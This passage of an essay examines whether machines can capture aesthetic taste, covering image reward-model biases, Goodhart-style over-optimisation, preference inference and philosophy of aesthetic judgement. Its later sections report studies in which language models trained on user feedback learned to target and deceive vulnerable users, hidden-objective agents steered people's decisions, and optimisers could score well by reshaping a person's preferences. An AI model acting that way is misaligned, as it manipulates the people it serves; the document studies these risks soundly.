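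But preference training does not always have this effect. Google's Nano Banana followed unconventional prompts well, and its scores fell by 9.4 points. The version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore was not significantly worse at following such prompts than the original. Flux Krea, which a company adjusted to its own team's taste instead of an average taste, did best among the Flux models. Guo and colleagues suggest that training on a particular taste may have left it more flexible, or that its developers may have adjusted it less.

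They also generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 preferred the matching face in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP preferred it in 96%, 79% and 95%. DanceFlux could draw happy faces on request but usually failed with negative emotions. If Ines wanted a melancholy mural for her study, a generator with this bias might keep making it cheerful.

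The last tests used images made by people. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur or film grain, and generated a clean picture of the same subject for each. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15, even though the prompts asked for the effects. About 10,000 paintings scored 5.86 on average, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. The paintings' average would have placed them tenth out of twelve on the HPSv3 leaderboard of August 2025, below most of the image generators.

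The painting scores are good evidence that HPSv3 does not measure artistic value, but weaker evidence that it mispredicts what most people like. Many people might choose a glossy generated landscape over *The Scream* for their living room. The tests with explicit requests are stronger evidence against HPSv3, because the user has said what she wants and a different kind of image still scores higher.

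### Whose average it is

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines another widely used score, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which rates images from 1 to 10. Developers have used it to evaluate generated images and to select training images, including for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Low scores can therefore keep a style out of a generator's training data.

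Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 images from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but nothing from the museum's departments of Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman art, or of the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Many objects in those departments are three-dimensional, so some of this may reflect a bias towards flat pictures rather than against those kinds of art.

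Paintings from the online encyclopedia WikiArt give a fairer comparison. The predictor gave scores of 6.5 or higher to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, but to only one of 762 works by Pablo Picasso. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings scored 6 or higher. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor would be better described as a measure of photorealism.

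They traced this bias to how Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the organisation LAION, built the predictor. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Most of the others were AI-generated images rated by 294 enthusiasts, and the rest were rated by 18 volunteers to help the model judge pictures containing text. Schuhmann chose how to combine these sources partly by his own taste.

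The photography data included about 210 votes per image, and the researchers who collected it had found that photographs with widely varying votes tended to be unconventional. Schuhmann trained the predictor only on each photograph's average vote, which left out how much the voters disagreed.

Few companies now disclose their training data, so the predictor's influence on current generators is unclear. The audit doesn't show that realistic images are a bad choice for someone who likes realism, and Ines might be happy with the images the predictor scores highly. But a developer who calls the predictor's score "aesthetic quality" hides a choice of style that she might have wanted to make herself.

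### Leaving out part of what someone values

A score based on one person's taste can still go wrong if it leaves something out. People usually state Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, in an ordinary catalogue, Ines may look longest at the patterns she likes best. But a designer who tries to maximise looking time may add jarring details that hold her attention and annoy her. Her looking time then no longer predicts which patterns she likes, although it did in the data used to choose the measure.

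*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when optimising an incomplete score must end badly. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. A program maximises a score that counts only some of these attributes.

Suppose a designer has 32 hours to make a wallpaper striking and restful, and its value to Ines is the sum of its scores for these two qualities. A score of a for either quality takes 2^a hours, so each further point doubles the total time needed for that quality. The computer program that plans the designer's time counts only strikingness.

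| Hours on strikingness | Strikingness | Restfulness | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.00 | 3.000 | 4.58 | 7.58 |
| 16.00 | 4.000 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 29.86 | 4.900 | 1.10 | 6.00 |
| 31.78 | 4.990 | −2.18 | 2.81 |
| 31.98 | 4.999 | −5.50 | −0.50 |

At first, the total rises along with strikingness, so early tests of the program would look encouraging. Beyond 16 hours, the total falls because the loss of restfulness outweighs each gain in strikingness. Strikingness can never reach 5, because that would take all 32 hours, but as it approaches 5, restfulness falls without limit.

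The theorem generalises this. Under two conditions, a program that keeps improving an incomplete score will eventually push the total value below any given level, whichever attributes the score counts and however the program searches. The first condition is, roughly, that a large enough change in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute the score omits can fall low enough.

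These conditions fit some decisions about taste better than others. If restfulness could not fall below 0, one hour of work would go to keeping it there, and the remaining 31 hours would raise strikingness to 4.95. The total would also be 4.95, which is poor but not disastrous. In a finished catalogue, there may be no trade-off, because the most striking pattern might also be very restful. The theorem is more worrying for a system that creates new things or keeps adjusting what someone sees, because such a system can keep trading away whatever the score leaves out.

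Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, good-quality engagement, variety and community well-being, but their score counts only the first two, which are easier to measure. In a simulation, the total value of all four rises, levels off and then falls as the system optimises this score. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers pick.

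The tests of DanceFlux show a milder version of this with a real image score. For unconventional prompts, its images averaged 12.8 on HPSv3, judged against the ordinary captions, compared with 9.1 for Flux Dev. But BLIP rated how well they matched the unconventional prompts at 0.81, compared with 0.89 for Flux Dev. Further training had made the images more conventionally attractive and less like what the user requested. The training objective included prompt matching, as measured by CLIP, but apparently either this measure had too little weight or CLIP did not capture these requests well enough.

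### When people adopt the score as their goal

People's values can shift to match a measure, a different problem from the one Goodhart's law describes, in which the measure stops tracking what people value. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this shift value capture. As Guo and colleagues summarise his account, a rich and subtle value enters a social setting in a simplified, often numerical form, which comes to dominate people's reasoning. Examples include step counts, likes on social media and students' grade averages. The simplified versions spread partly because they are so clear.

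Suppose Ines starts using an app that scores rooms for harmony. She has always liked odd combinations, but she notices that removing a green lamp raises her score from 71 to 78. After a year of such changes, she may decorate for the score without asking herself whether she likes the room. A survey could then find that she is very satisfied with the app, because the standard she uses to judge it has changed. Nguyen would worry that she has handed over some control of her own values.

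Guo and colleagues apply this idea to image generation, where developers who want beautiful images come to aim for high reward scores. They coin the term "reversed alignment" for the possibility that people adapt their taste to the generator, a hypothesis they did not test on users. A simple measure can also help people pursue a value they already hold, as a step count may help someone who wants to walk more. The warning sign would be that the person keeps trying to raise the number when doing so no longer serves that purpose.

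### Personal scores and multiple scores

One remedy for averaging is to give each person their own score, as in the hotel where each guest gets a favourite pattern. A score for Ines would need her own ratings, and how much it helped would depend on how much of taste is private. For image generators, Guo and colleagues mention a method by Jin and Chua that adds a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each user. They note that its tests did not include deliberately degraded images, so it is unclear how well the method would serve someone who likes such images.

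A score based on one person's ratings can still leave out things that matter to that person. If Ines rates patterns after seeing them on a screen for a few seconds, even a perfect model of her ratings won't capture how she feels about a pattern after a month in the room with it. Optimising harder for the predicted rating will find patterns that make a better first impression, but she may not like them any better after a month.

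As another remedy, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers replace a general score for beauty with several descriptive ones, such as a score for photorealism. Ines could then ask for a pattern with little realism and a lot of contrast, and change her mind without anyone having to retrain the system. But the list of scores can still be incomplete or biased. According to Guo and colleagues, VisionReward, which breaks preference down into separate scores, overemphasises brightness and positive emotion.

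Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a range of possible scores, which is wider where raters disagree. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot replies in which some raters had picked the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The model had no information about which raters had used which criterion. When they trained it on the two sets of comparisons separately, the replies themselves accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in the scores. When they combined the sets, this fell to 53%, which revealed the hidden disagreement.

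They then had another version of the model judge each reply by the low end of its range. When a prompt was designed to trick the chatbot, this version preferred a harmful reply 13% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard reward model. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness was slightly lower, at 66% instead of 68%.

Such caution makes sense for harmful replies but could make a wallpaper recommender's choices very dull. If half of people love a pattern and half hate it, the bottom of its range of scores is very low, so the cautious rule would choose a pattern that nobody minds. For taste, it would be better to ask Ines what she thinks when the range is wide.

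Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies for a score that omits something Ines values. One is to stop the program from changing any attribute that the score leaves out, so that every gain in the score is a real gain. This is hard when nobody has a complete list of what Ines values. The other is to let her keep revising the score. When the designer has spent 8 hours on strikingness and 24 on restfulness, an extra hour on strikingness adds about three times as much value as one on restfulness. Ines should therefore tell the program to increase strikingness, then stop it when each has 16 hours.

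They prove that repeated corrections of this kind can guarantee improvement if the program doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. Combining correction with the rule against changing omitted attributes can lead to the best possible result. But the proof assumes the person can tell at each stage which attributes matter most to her.

### Choosing at each step instead of writing a formula

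A system can also do without a written or learned score and let people repeatedly pick what they like. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) describes a website where visitors selected the images they found appealing from a group of simple ones. The program then combined and slightly altered the selected images to make a new group. A small network generated each image by calculating the brightness of every point from its position, and these networks could grow more complex over the generations.

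Visitors could publish an image when they were satisfied with it, and others could continue from it in their own direction. This feature, called branching, avoids averaging conflicting tastes. Earlier systems combined many people's votes to guide a single line of images, which could lead to mediocre compromises. Branching also helps with fatigue, because one person usually tires after 10 to 20 generations, but the next visitor can carry on from there.

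By 2011, users had published over 7,000 images from more than 140,000 generations in total. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley later reported almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years. But Secretan and colleagues acknowledged that the results were not as good as the work of expert designers and that most visitors showed little interest in breeding images.

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) then chose six of the published images and set each as a target for the same program. A score for resemblance to the target replaced the human choices. The program reached the simpler images, but with much larger networks than necessary, and failed to reach the more complex ones. It was capable of producing them, since it had already produced all six when people made the choices.

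The history of one Picbreeder image, a skull, suggests why. It took 74 generations to evolve, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A program that scored each image by its resemblance to a skull would probably have discarded them, but users kept them because they were appealing in themselves. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful it is for choosing the next step.

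This is strong evidence that a distant target can mislead a search, but it is not evidence that machines cannot optimise taste. The program in the experiment maximised resemblance to a finished picture, whereas Picbreeder's users chose what they liked at each step. A model that predicted what a user would find appealing might have kept the crescent and the doughnut too. Woolley and Stanley report that it was futile for people too to set out to breed a particular image, such as a butterfly, while beginners with no such plan often found something appealing within 10 to 30 generations.

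The difficulty also depended on the search method. Current image generators can draw a skull on request because they have learned from a huge number of pictures. Choosing step by step is still useful when someone cannot describe what they want. *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (Hall and Yaman, 2024) combined the two approaches by letting people guide an evolutionary search through the images a neural network had learned to produce.

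Ines could use a similar system to breed a wallpaper pattern without defining beauty or averaging other people's tastes. But her clicks would reflect only what she can judge on a screen. A pattern could win twenty rounds because it looks exciting next to the others, and then keep her awake at night. She would be wise to hang a sample on the bedroom wall before ordering the rest.

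## Preferences that are unclear, change or form through choosing

A wallpaper program that learns from Ines's clicks assumes that she already has preferences and that her clicks show them. But her choices may fit several different sets of preferences. She may also have no preference until someone asks for one, and living with a pattern may change what she likes. Each possibility gives premise 3 some new support, because no function can capture a preference that does not exist yet.

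### What a choice reveals

Suppose Tom watches home-renovation videos for two hours every night but tells everyone that he dislikes them. Programs that learn preferences from behaviour usually assume that people choose what they value most, apart from random slips, so they would conclude that Tom likes the videos. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a program cannot infer people's preferences from their behaviour without some assumption about how the two are related, even if it favours the simplest explanation.

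One model describes a person, Tom, with two functions. The reward function R gives the value Tom places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns those values into behaviour, and includes all his good sense, biases and weaknesses. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), which many different pairs of p and R could produce.

| What Tom values | How he turns values into action | How a machine should help |
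|---|---|---|
| Watching is worth 1, stopping 0 | He picks the action with the highest value | Queue more videos |
| Watching is worth −1, stopping 0 | He picks the action with the lowest value | Block the videos |
| Everything is worth 0 | He watches whatever his values are | Nothing it does matters |
| Watching is worth a little at first, then less than sleep | He finds it hard to resist the next video | Help him stop on time |

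Watching Tom for longer would not show which row is true. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Tom would do in every situation, and all the rows still fit his behaviour. His complaints don't show which row is true either, because complaining is also behaviour, and a perfectly rational Tom might enjoy both the videos and grumbling about them.

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Turning the first row into the second takes only two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner, so the two descriptions are almost equally long. The realistic fourth row is probably longer than both, because it has to specify how strong each of Tom's weaknesses is and when it shows. Armstrong and Mindermann support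 this last claim with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. But the first two descriptions are so close in length that we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their opposites.

People infer each other's preferences all the time, and they make allowances for human weakness when they do. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that makes similar allowances. It takes into account that people may have false beliefs, and that they may discount the future in a way that makes them change their plans. In a simple version of this discounting, a reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 55 and takes the $100. If the offers are for 30 and 31 days from now, she compares 100/31, or 3.23, with 110/32, or 3.44, and plans to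 wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, she is again comparing 100 with 55, so she takes the $100.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Given data on someone who chose doughnuts on two trips and the café on one, the program inferred a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. A version that didn't allow for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, then asked them to explain Alice's and Beth's routes. Participants found it most plausible that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it.

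Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such judgements. They conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that a developer has to build some of these into the machine. For wallpaper, even the very modest assumption that Ines is not trying to pick patterns she hates helps a lot. The result therefore shows that no amount of data will reveal her taste on its own, but a machine that starts with sensible assumptions might still learn it.

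The assumptions must also allow for people who are still finding out what suits them. If Ines is new to decorating, her first few choices may be poor by her own standards. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied how to infer what such a learner is trying to achieve. They proved that some methods are guaranteed to work when the learner improves in certain ways, and that no such guarantee is possible in other settings.

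### When longer viewing means less satisfaction

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out what happens when a well-meaning company ignores these problems. They compare the company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right thing to do.

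In their model, Tom has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each video there is a chance q that he still wants more. Once he has had enough, he would like to leave, but each video has a chance p of hooking his impulsive side, and then he watches the next one anyway. Let v be the average value to him of a video he wants, and W the value of whatever else he could do with the time. His expected benefit S from a visit and the expected number of videos T are

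S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the videos he wants, and the second covers the videos he watches after he has had enough. If S would be negative, his forward-looking side never opens the app. The table uses v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Videos on offer | q | p | Videos watched | Benefit to Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
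| Videos that hold his interest longer | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Videos that hook him half the time | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 | 1 |
| Videos that hook him two-thirds of the time | 0.75 | 0.67 | 6 | 0 |
| Videos that hook him three-quarters of the time | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

A company that records only viewing would see it rise from four videos to five in both the second and third rows, although Tom gains in one and loses in the other. If the company can change only p, viewing is highest when Tom's benefit has fallen to zero. Beyond that point he quits altogether, which would puzzle the company because its figures had been rising steadily. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a higher p can help, up to a point, if the videos that hook people are better too.

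This model is theoretical, so it cannot show how many real viewers are like Tom. Kleinberg and colleagues also make a normative assumption by counting only the preferences of Tom's forward-looking side as his actual ones. That seems right for someone who loses sleep to videos he regrets watching, but less clearly right for someone who plans to read only serious novels and greatly enjoys thrillers instead. Sotala tentatively suggests giving more weight to what people like than to what they merely want, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. On that view, the reader's enjoyment counts in favour of thrillers, and a machine would have to ask Tom how he feels while he is watching the videos.

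### Preferences that a question creates

Even a machine with the right assumptions can find only preferences that exist. In an experiment published in 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, to 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price. For each product, they said whether they would pay that price and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could lead to real purchases, so they had a reason to answer carefully.

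Students with numbers in the top half offered between 57% and 107% more than those in the bottom half, depending on the product, although the digits should not have affected their offers. For a cordless keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. The students seem to have worked out what the keyboard was worth to them only when asked, using whatever number was in their heads.

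Nearly everyone still offered more for the better of two wines, but the lowest fifth offered about $9 and $12 for the two bottles, and the highest fifth about $28 and $38. Ariely and colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness, meaning that people offer sensibly different amounts for different products, but the overall level of their offers depends on chance. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of this kind in similar experiments in 2012.

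The experiment also asked about prices, and a student can know exactly how much he enjoys chocolate without knowing what that enjoyment is worth in dollars. To choose among Ines's patterns, a machine needs to know how she ranks them, and the order of the wines stayed the same. But a program that asks "Would you give this 9 out of 10?" before Ines has thought about a pattern may partly create the rating it records, so letting her compare two patterns side by side would be safer.

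### Committing to an option

People can also create a preference on purpose. When two options are on a par, Chang thinks a person can commit to one and so give herself a reason to choose it. Chang distinguishes reasons that come from the options, such as the light in the seaside house, from reasons that a person creates by an act of will. If Ines commits to the crooked old cottage, its character becomes a stronger reason for her than it is for a friend who shares her tastes but hasn't made that commitment.

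On Chang's account, the reasons in the options come first, and Ines can create a decisive reason by committing only where they leave the matter open. So she cannot justify preferring a damp basement by committing to it. But if she can create a reason at will, she can presumably also remove it at will, and it is hard to see how such a reason binds her. Perhaps it need not bind her for long, because once she has moved in and planted the garden, she will have ordinary reasons to stay.

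Psychologists have found evidence that choosing something changes how much people like it, though this evidence does not test Chang's claim about reasons. In 1956 Jack Brehm had women rate household appliances, choose one of two to keep, and then rate them all again. They rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw in such experiments. If Ines rates two lamps equally and then picks the brass one, she may have liked it slightly more all along, and her second ratings may show this even if choosing changed nothing. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maya Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman covered experiments designed to avoid the flaw and still found an effect.

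If a machine had picked the seaside house for Ines, she might have grown just as fond of it. Her later satisfaction would then be poor evidence that the machine had found a preference she already had.

### Tasting durian and having a child

Sometimes a person cannot tell what she would like because she has never had the experience. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone choosing whether to eat durian, a Southeast Asian fruit with a notorious smell, for the first time. Suppose that Ines has to choose between durian and pineapple for breakfast. Paul's argument can be put as follows:

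1. To choose rationally between two experiences by what they would be like, Ines must be able to value what each would be like for her.
2. She can do this only if she knows what each would be like.
3. Nobody knows what durian tastes like before tasting it.
4. So Ines cannot choose rationally between durian and pineapple by what they would be like.

Most critics reject premise 2. Elizabeth Harman argues that people can learn what they need to know about a new experience from others' testimony. Ines does not need to imagine the taste if she has good evidence of how much she will enjoy it. Suppose that, among people who share her liking for strong cheese, 30% rate durian 9 out of 10 and 70% rate it 2. Its expected rating is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.1. If she rates pineapple 6, she should have pineapple today.

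Her choice also affects later breakfasts. She loses 1.9 points on average by trying durian, but there is a 30% chance that she will love it and gain 3 points every time she has it again. That chance adds an average of 0.9 points for each later breakfast, so trying durian is worthwhile if there will be at least three. Paul allows that people may rationally choose durian to discover what it is like. It may also be worth trying for the sake of later pleasure.

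A machine may therefore predict Ines's first reaction to durian better than she can, because it has thousands of other people's ratings and she has no experience from which to imagine the taste. Paul objects that someone who simply follows such ratings is no longer choosing from her own point of view. That loss seems small when she is choosing breakfast, but it matters more as the stakes rise.

Paul's main example of a life choice is whether to have a first child. Having a child also brings experiences that a person cannot imagine beforehand, and it may change what she cares about. A survey might show that most people like Ines who became parents are glad they did, but perhaps they are glad because parenthood changed their standards. If Ines now values silence and long journeys above almost everything, even an accurate survey could leave open whether she should be guided by a future self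 who hardly misses them.

### Weighing past, present and future selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew offers a way to make decisions when a person's values change over time. He treats the person's selves at different times somewhat like members of a group, and takes a weighted average of how much each values an outcome. Suppose that Ines's past, present and future selves would value a life with a child at 2, 4 and 9, and a life without one at 7, 7 and 6. With weights of 10%, 50% and 40%, having a child scores 5.8 and not having one scores 6.6. If the present self's weight falls to 30% and the future self's rises to 60%, having a child scores higher, at 6.8 against 6.4.

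Past selves get some weight because people sometimes owe something to projects they once sacrificed a lot for. A future self might get less weight if she would have little in common with Ines today. Pettigrew does not think one set of weights is right for everyone, so a machine using his method would have to get Ines's weights from her. It would also need to compare how strongly different selves feel, which raises Robbins's doubt about comparing the feelings of different people.

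Pettigrew's method is meant for a person deciding about her own life. If an optimiser uses it, the weight on future selves is dangerous, because the optimiser could raise the average by making Ines easier to please.

### Scoring well by changing the person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues analysed this danger in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In one of their examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her at the start.

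In a second example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who scores each further one at 100. After three, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the system adds up how Bob feels at each moment and looks more than two steps ahead, its best plan is always to convert him.

In the failures of optimisation described earlier, a score stopped tracking what people valued. Bob's scores, by contrast, are accurate throughout, because he really does come to enjoy the theories. The subjectivity of pleasantness makes the problem worse. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* points out that a pill that made someone think murder is right would not make murder right. But a pill that made Ines love beige would make beige pleasant to her. If premise 1 is true, a machine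 can make its predictions about her come true by changing her responses.

Choosing more carefully whose judgement counts might seem to be the remedy. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives, and the table shows five of them.

| What the system maximises | Why it seems reasonable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system converts Bob |
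| Approval at the end | People judge better with hindsight | The system may have produced the final verdict by manipulation |
| Approval by the person's first standards | Changing those standards earns nothing | The person cannot outgrow them |
| Approval by the standards the person would have had without the system | It leaves room for natural change | The system cannot help someone develop better standards |
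| Approval of the next action only | The system cannot plan a slow conversion | It may choose clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |

A system that keeps to a person's initial standards can still influence them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system designed to satisfy that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

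They also propose a more cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every version of the person that could result would like its behaviour at least as much as its doing nothing. This would allow a decorating app to teach Ines the names of pattern styles, if neither the Ines who learns them nor the Ines who doesn't would object. But the rule often permits only doing nothing, as in Bob's case, because his original self objects to any conspiracy theories.

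### How far AI systems influence people

Bob is a made-up case, but experiments can test whether real systems behave this way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to earn positive feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify them and behave properly with the rest, so an average satisfaction score would hardly have revealed the problem. However, the simulated users may have been easier to fool than people.

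*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants rated options before and after talking to an AI agent, and some of the agents had hidden objectives. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), such agents could steer people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions even without being told which tactics to use. Participants rated the manipulative agents much like the neutral one, so asking people whether they like a system is a poor way to tell whether it is manipulating them.

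In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less friendly and personal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the model. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

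At the first session, people rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Yet people with the relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. How much people wanted the AI's company no longer fully matched how much they liked it. Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to people's psychological or social health.

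The effects were modest, and sadness rose most in the last week, when everyone was about to lose daily access. The experiment shows that ratings after a first meeting overestimate how much people will like a friendly system a month later. A developer who trains on such ratings would favour a trait that people come to like less but still want more of. The experiment doesn't show that a machine can learn to make people attached, because the researchers set the level of friendliness themselves.

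Recommendation systems also influence taste. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) cites research in which such systems made people's consumption more alike over time without making them more satisfied. If Ines's app shows her mostly grey rooms because most users click on grey, she may come to like grey, and the app's record will then make its choices look correct. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a deliberate version of this, in which a system gradually leads its user to want what its owner wants.

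### Educating a taste or manipulating it

Not all influence of this kind is bad. Suppose a system takes Bob to hear string quartets. He suffers through the first, then comes to love them. The scores could be the same as for the conspiracy theories, −100 once and 100 each time after that. Carroll and colleagues note of their own example that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. These scores are therefore not enough to distinguish education from manipulation.

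Education differs from manipulation partly in its openness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that much of AI's influence on people is harmless or even helpful, and describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. By this standard, an app educates Ines if it tells her "I'm showing you Victorian patterns because you asked to learn about them", but manipulates her if it quietly shows her more of a sponsor's range each week. However, a friend who plays jazz in the car may change her taste without either of them noticing, and few people would call this manipulation. His influence would be more suspicious if he owned shares in the record label and didn't tell her.

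How a preference changes also matters. Arbital distinguishes valid arguments from those that merely change minds, and gives the example of a spinning pattern that hacks the viewer's brain. Most changes of taste don't come from arguments, but helping someone perceive a thing is similarly different from making them want it regardless of what it is like. Hume's good judge improves through practice and comparison, and a teacher can test for that improvement. If Ines has learned something about Victorian wallpaper, she should be able to tell a hand-printed pattern from a crude copy and explain what she now sees in it. If she likes it more only because the app praised her whenever she clicked on ferns, she will probably be no better at telling ferns apart.

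People can't easily consent to a taste they don't yet have. Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), discusses a student who takes a music course because she senses that the music has something worth loving, although she can't yet hear what it is. She can approve in advance of the course, the teacher and her freedom to leave, but not of the particular result. Her approval afterwards also counts for something, but it can't be the only test, since Alice and Bob approved afterwards too.

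An honest decorating app could ask Ines for that kind of consent. It could tell her which patterns it is promoting to her and who profits from them, and let her turn the promotion off. It could also occasionally show her random patterns that it hasn't promoted to her, and check whether she still likes what she liked before she installed it. If the sponsor's patterns were the only ones of those she still liked, she would have good reason to delete the app.

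## Whether a machine can judge beauty or choose on a person's behalf

Suppose Ines's decorating app predicts her taste well and is honest about who profits from it. Under Premise 4, it still has not judged anything, because predicting a judgement is not judging. Manovich and Arielli (2021), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, use the term "artificial judgment" for systems that score a work, or even predict what people would say about it. "Judgement" may be the wrong word for this. But Ines could still let the app choose her wallpaper, so whether a machine can judge beauty and whether it can choose for someone are separate questions.

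### The acquaintance principle

The philosopher Richard Wollheim gave the best-known reason for denying that a prediction can be a judgement. His acquaintance principle, published in 1980, holds that a judgement of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of the object. He added that people cannot pass such judgements to one another "except within very narrow limits". The principle leads to a short argument about machines:

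1. A judgement of beauty must rest on the judge's own experience of the object.
2. A system without feelings or other experiences has no experience of any object.
3. So such a system cannot judge beauty. It can only report what people have judged or predict what they would judge.

Wollheim's principle is plausible only if it is loosened somewhat, because Ines can judge many patterns from a good photograph without seeing the paper itself. Some philosophers think that conceptual art refutes even a looser version, but Sauchelli's *In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* argues that it does not.

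It is harder to say what "judgement" means in the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) describes two main views. On one, a judgement is a state of appreciation, in which someone experiences a thing's qualities as valuable. The principle is then almost true by definition, since nobody can appreciate a wallpaper just by hearing that it is beautiful. On the other, a judgement is a belief that the wallpaper is beautiful, and philosophers disagree about whether people can get such beliefs second-hand. The argument about machines is therefore safest when limited to the claim that a system without experiences does not appreciate the wallpaper. It does not show that the system's verdict is wrong or badly supported.

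### A critic who has not looked

Suppose a critic named Mara has to write about a wallpaper she has never seen. Three colleagues she trusts tell her it is beautiful but don't say why. Optimists about aesthetic testimony think she may sometimes form her judgement on this basis, and pessimists deny this. Some pessimists hold that her colleagues' word cannot give her knowledge of the wallpaper's beauty. Others, such as Robert Hopkins, hold that it can, but that a further norm forbids her to use it.

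Pessimists point out how odd it would be for Mara to write "This wallpaper is beautiful". Nobody minds if a man says that the bus stop is on Main Street when he has only heard it from a neighbour, but it seems wrong for him to call Picasso's *Guernica* harrowing if he has never seen it. Adding "but I haven't seen it" makes the remark sound odder.

Optimists can reply that the fault is in saying such things, not in believing them. People readily believe what others tell them about the beauty of distant landscapes or lost works of art. They also spend a lot of time and money seeing works that critics have praised, which would be hard to explain if they had little idea whether the works were good. But critics usually also describe the work and give reasons, so their readers rarely rely on the verdict alone.

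Mara may therefore be justified in believing that the wallpaper is beautiful, but her readers would feel cheated, because a review implies that the reviewer has seen the wallpaper. A language model that has only processed other people's reviews is in a similar position, so "Critics find it beautiful" would be a more honest answer than "It is beautiful".

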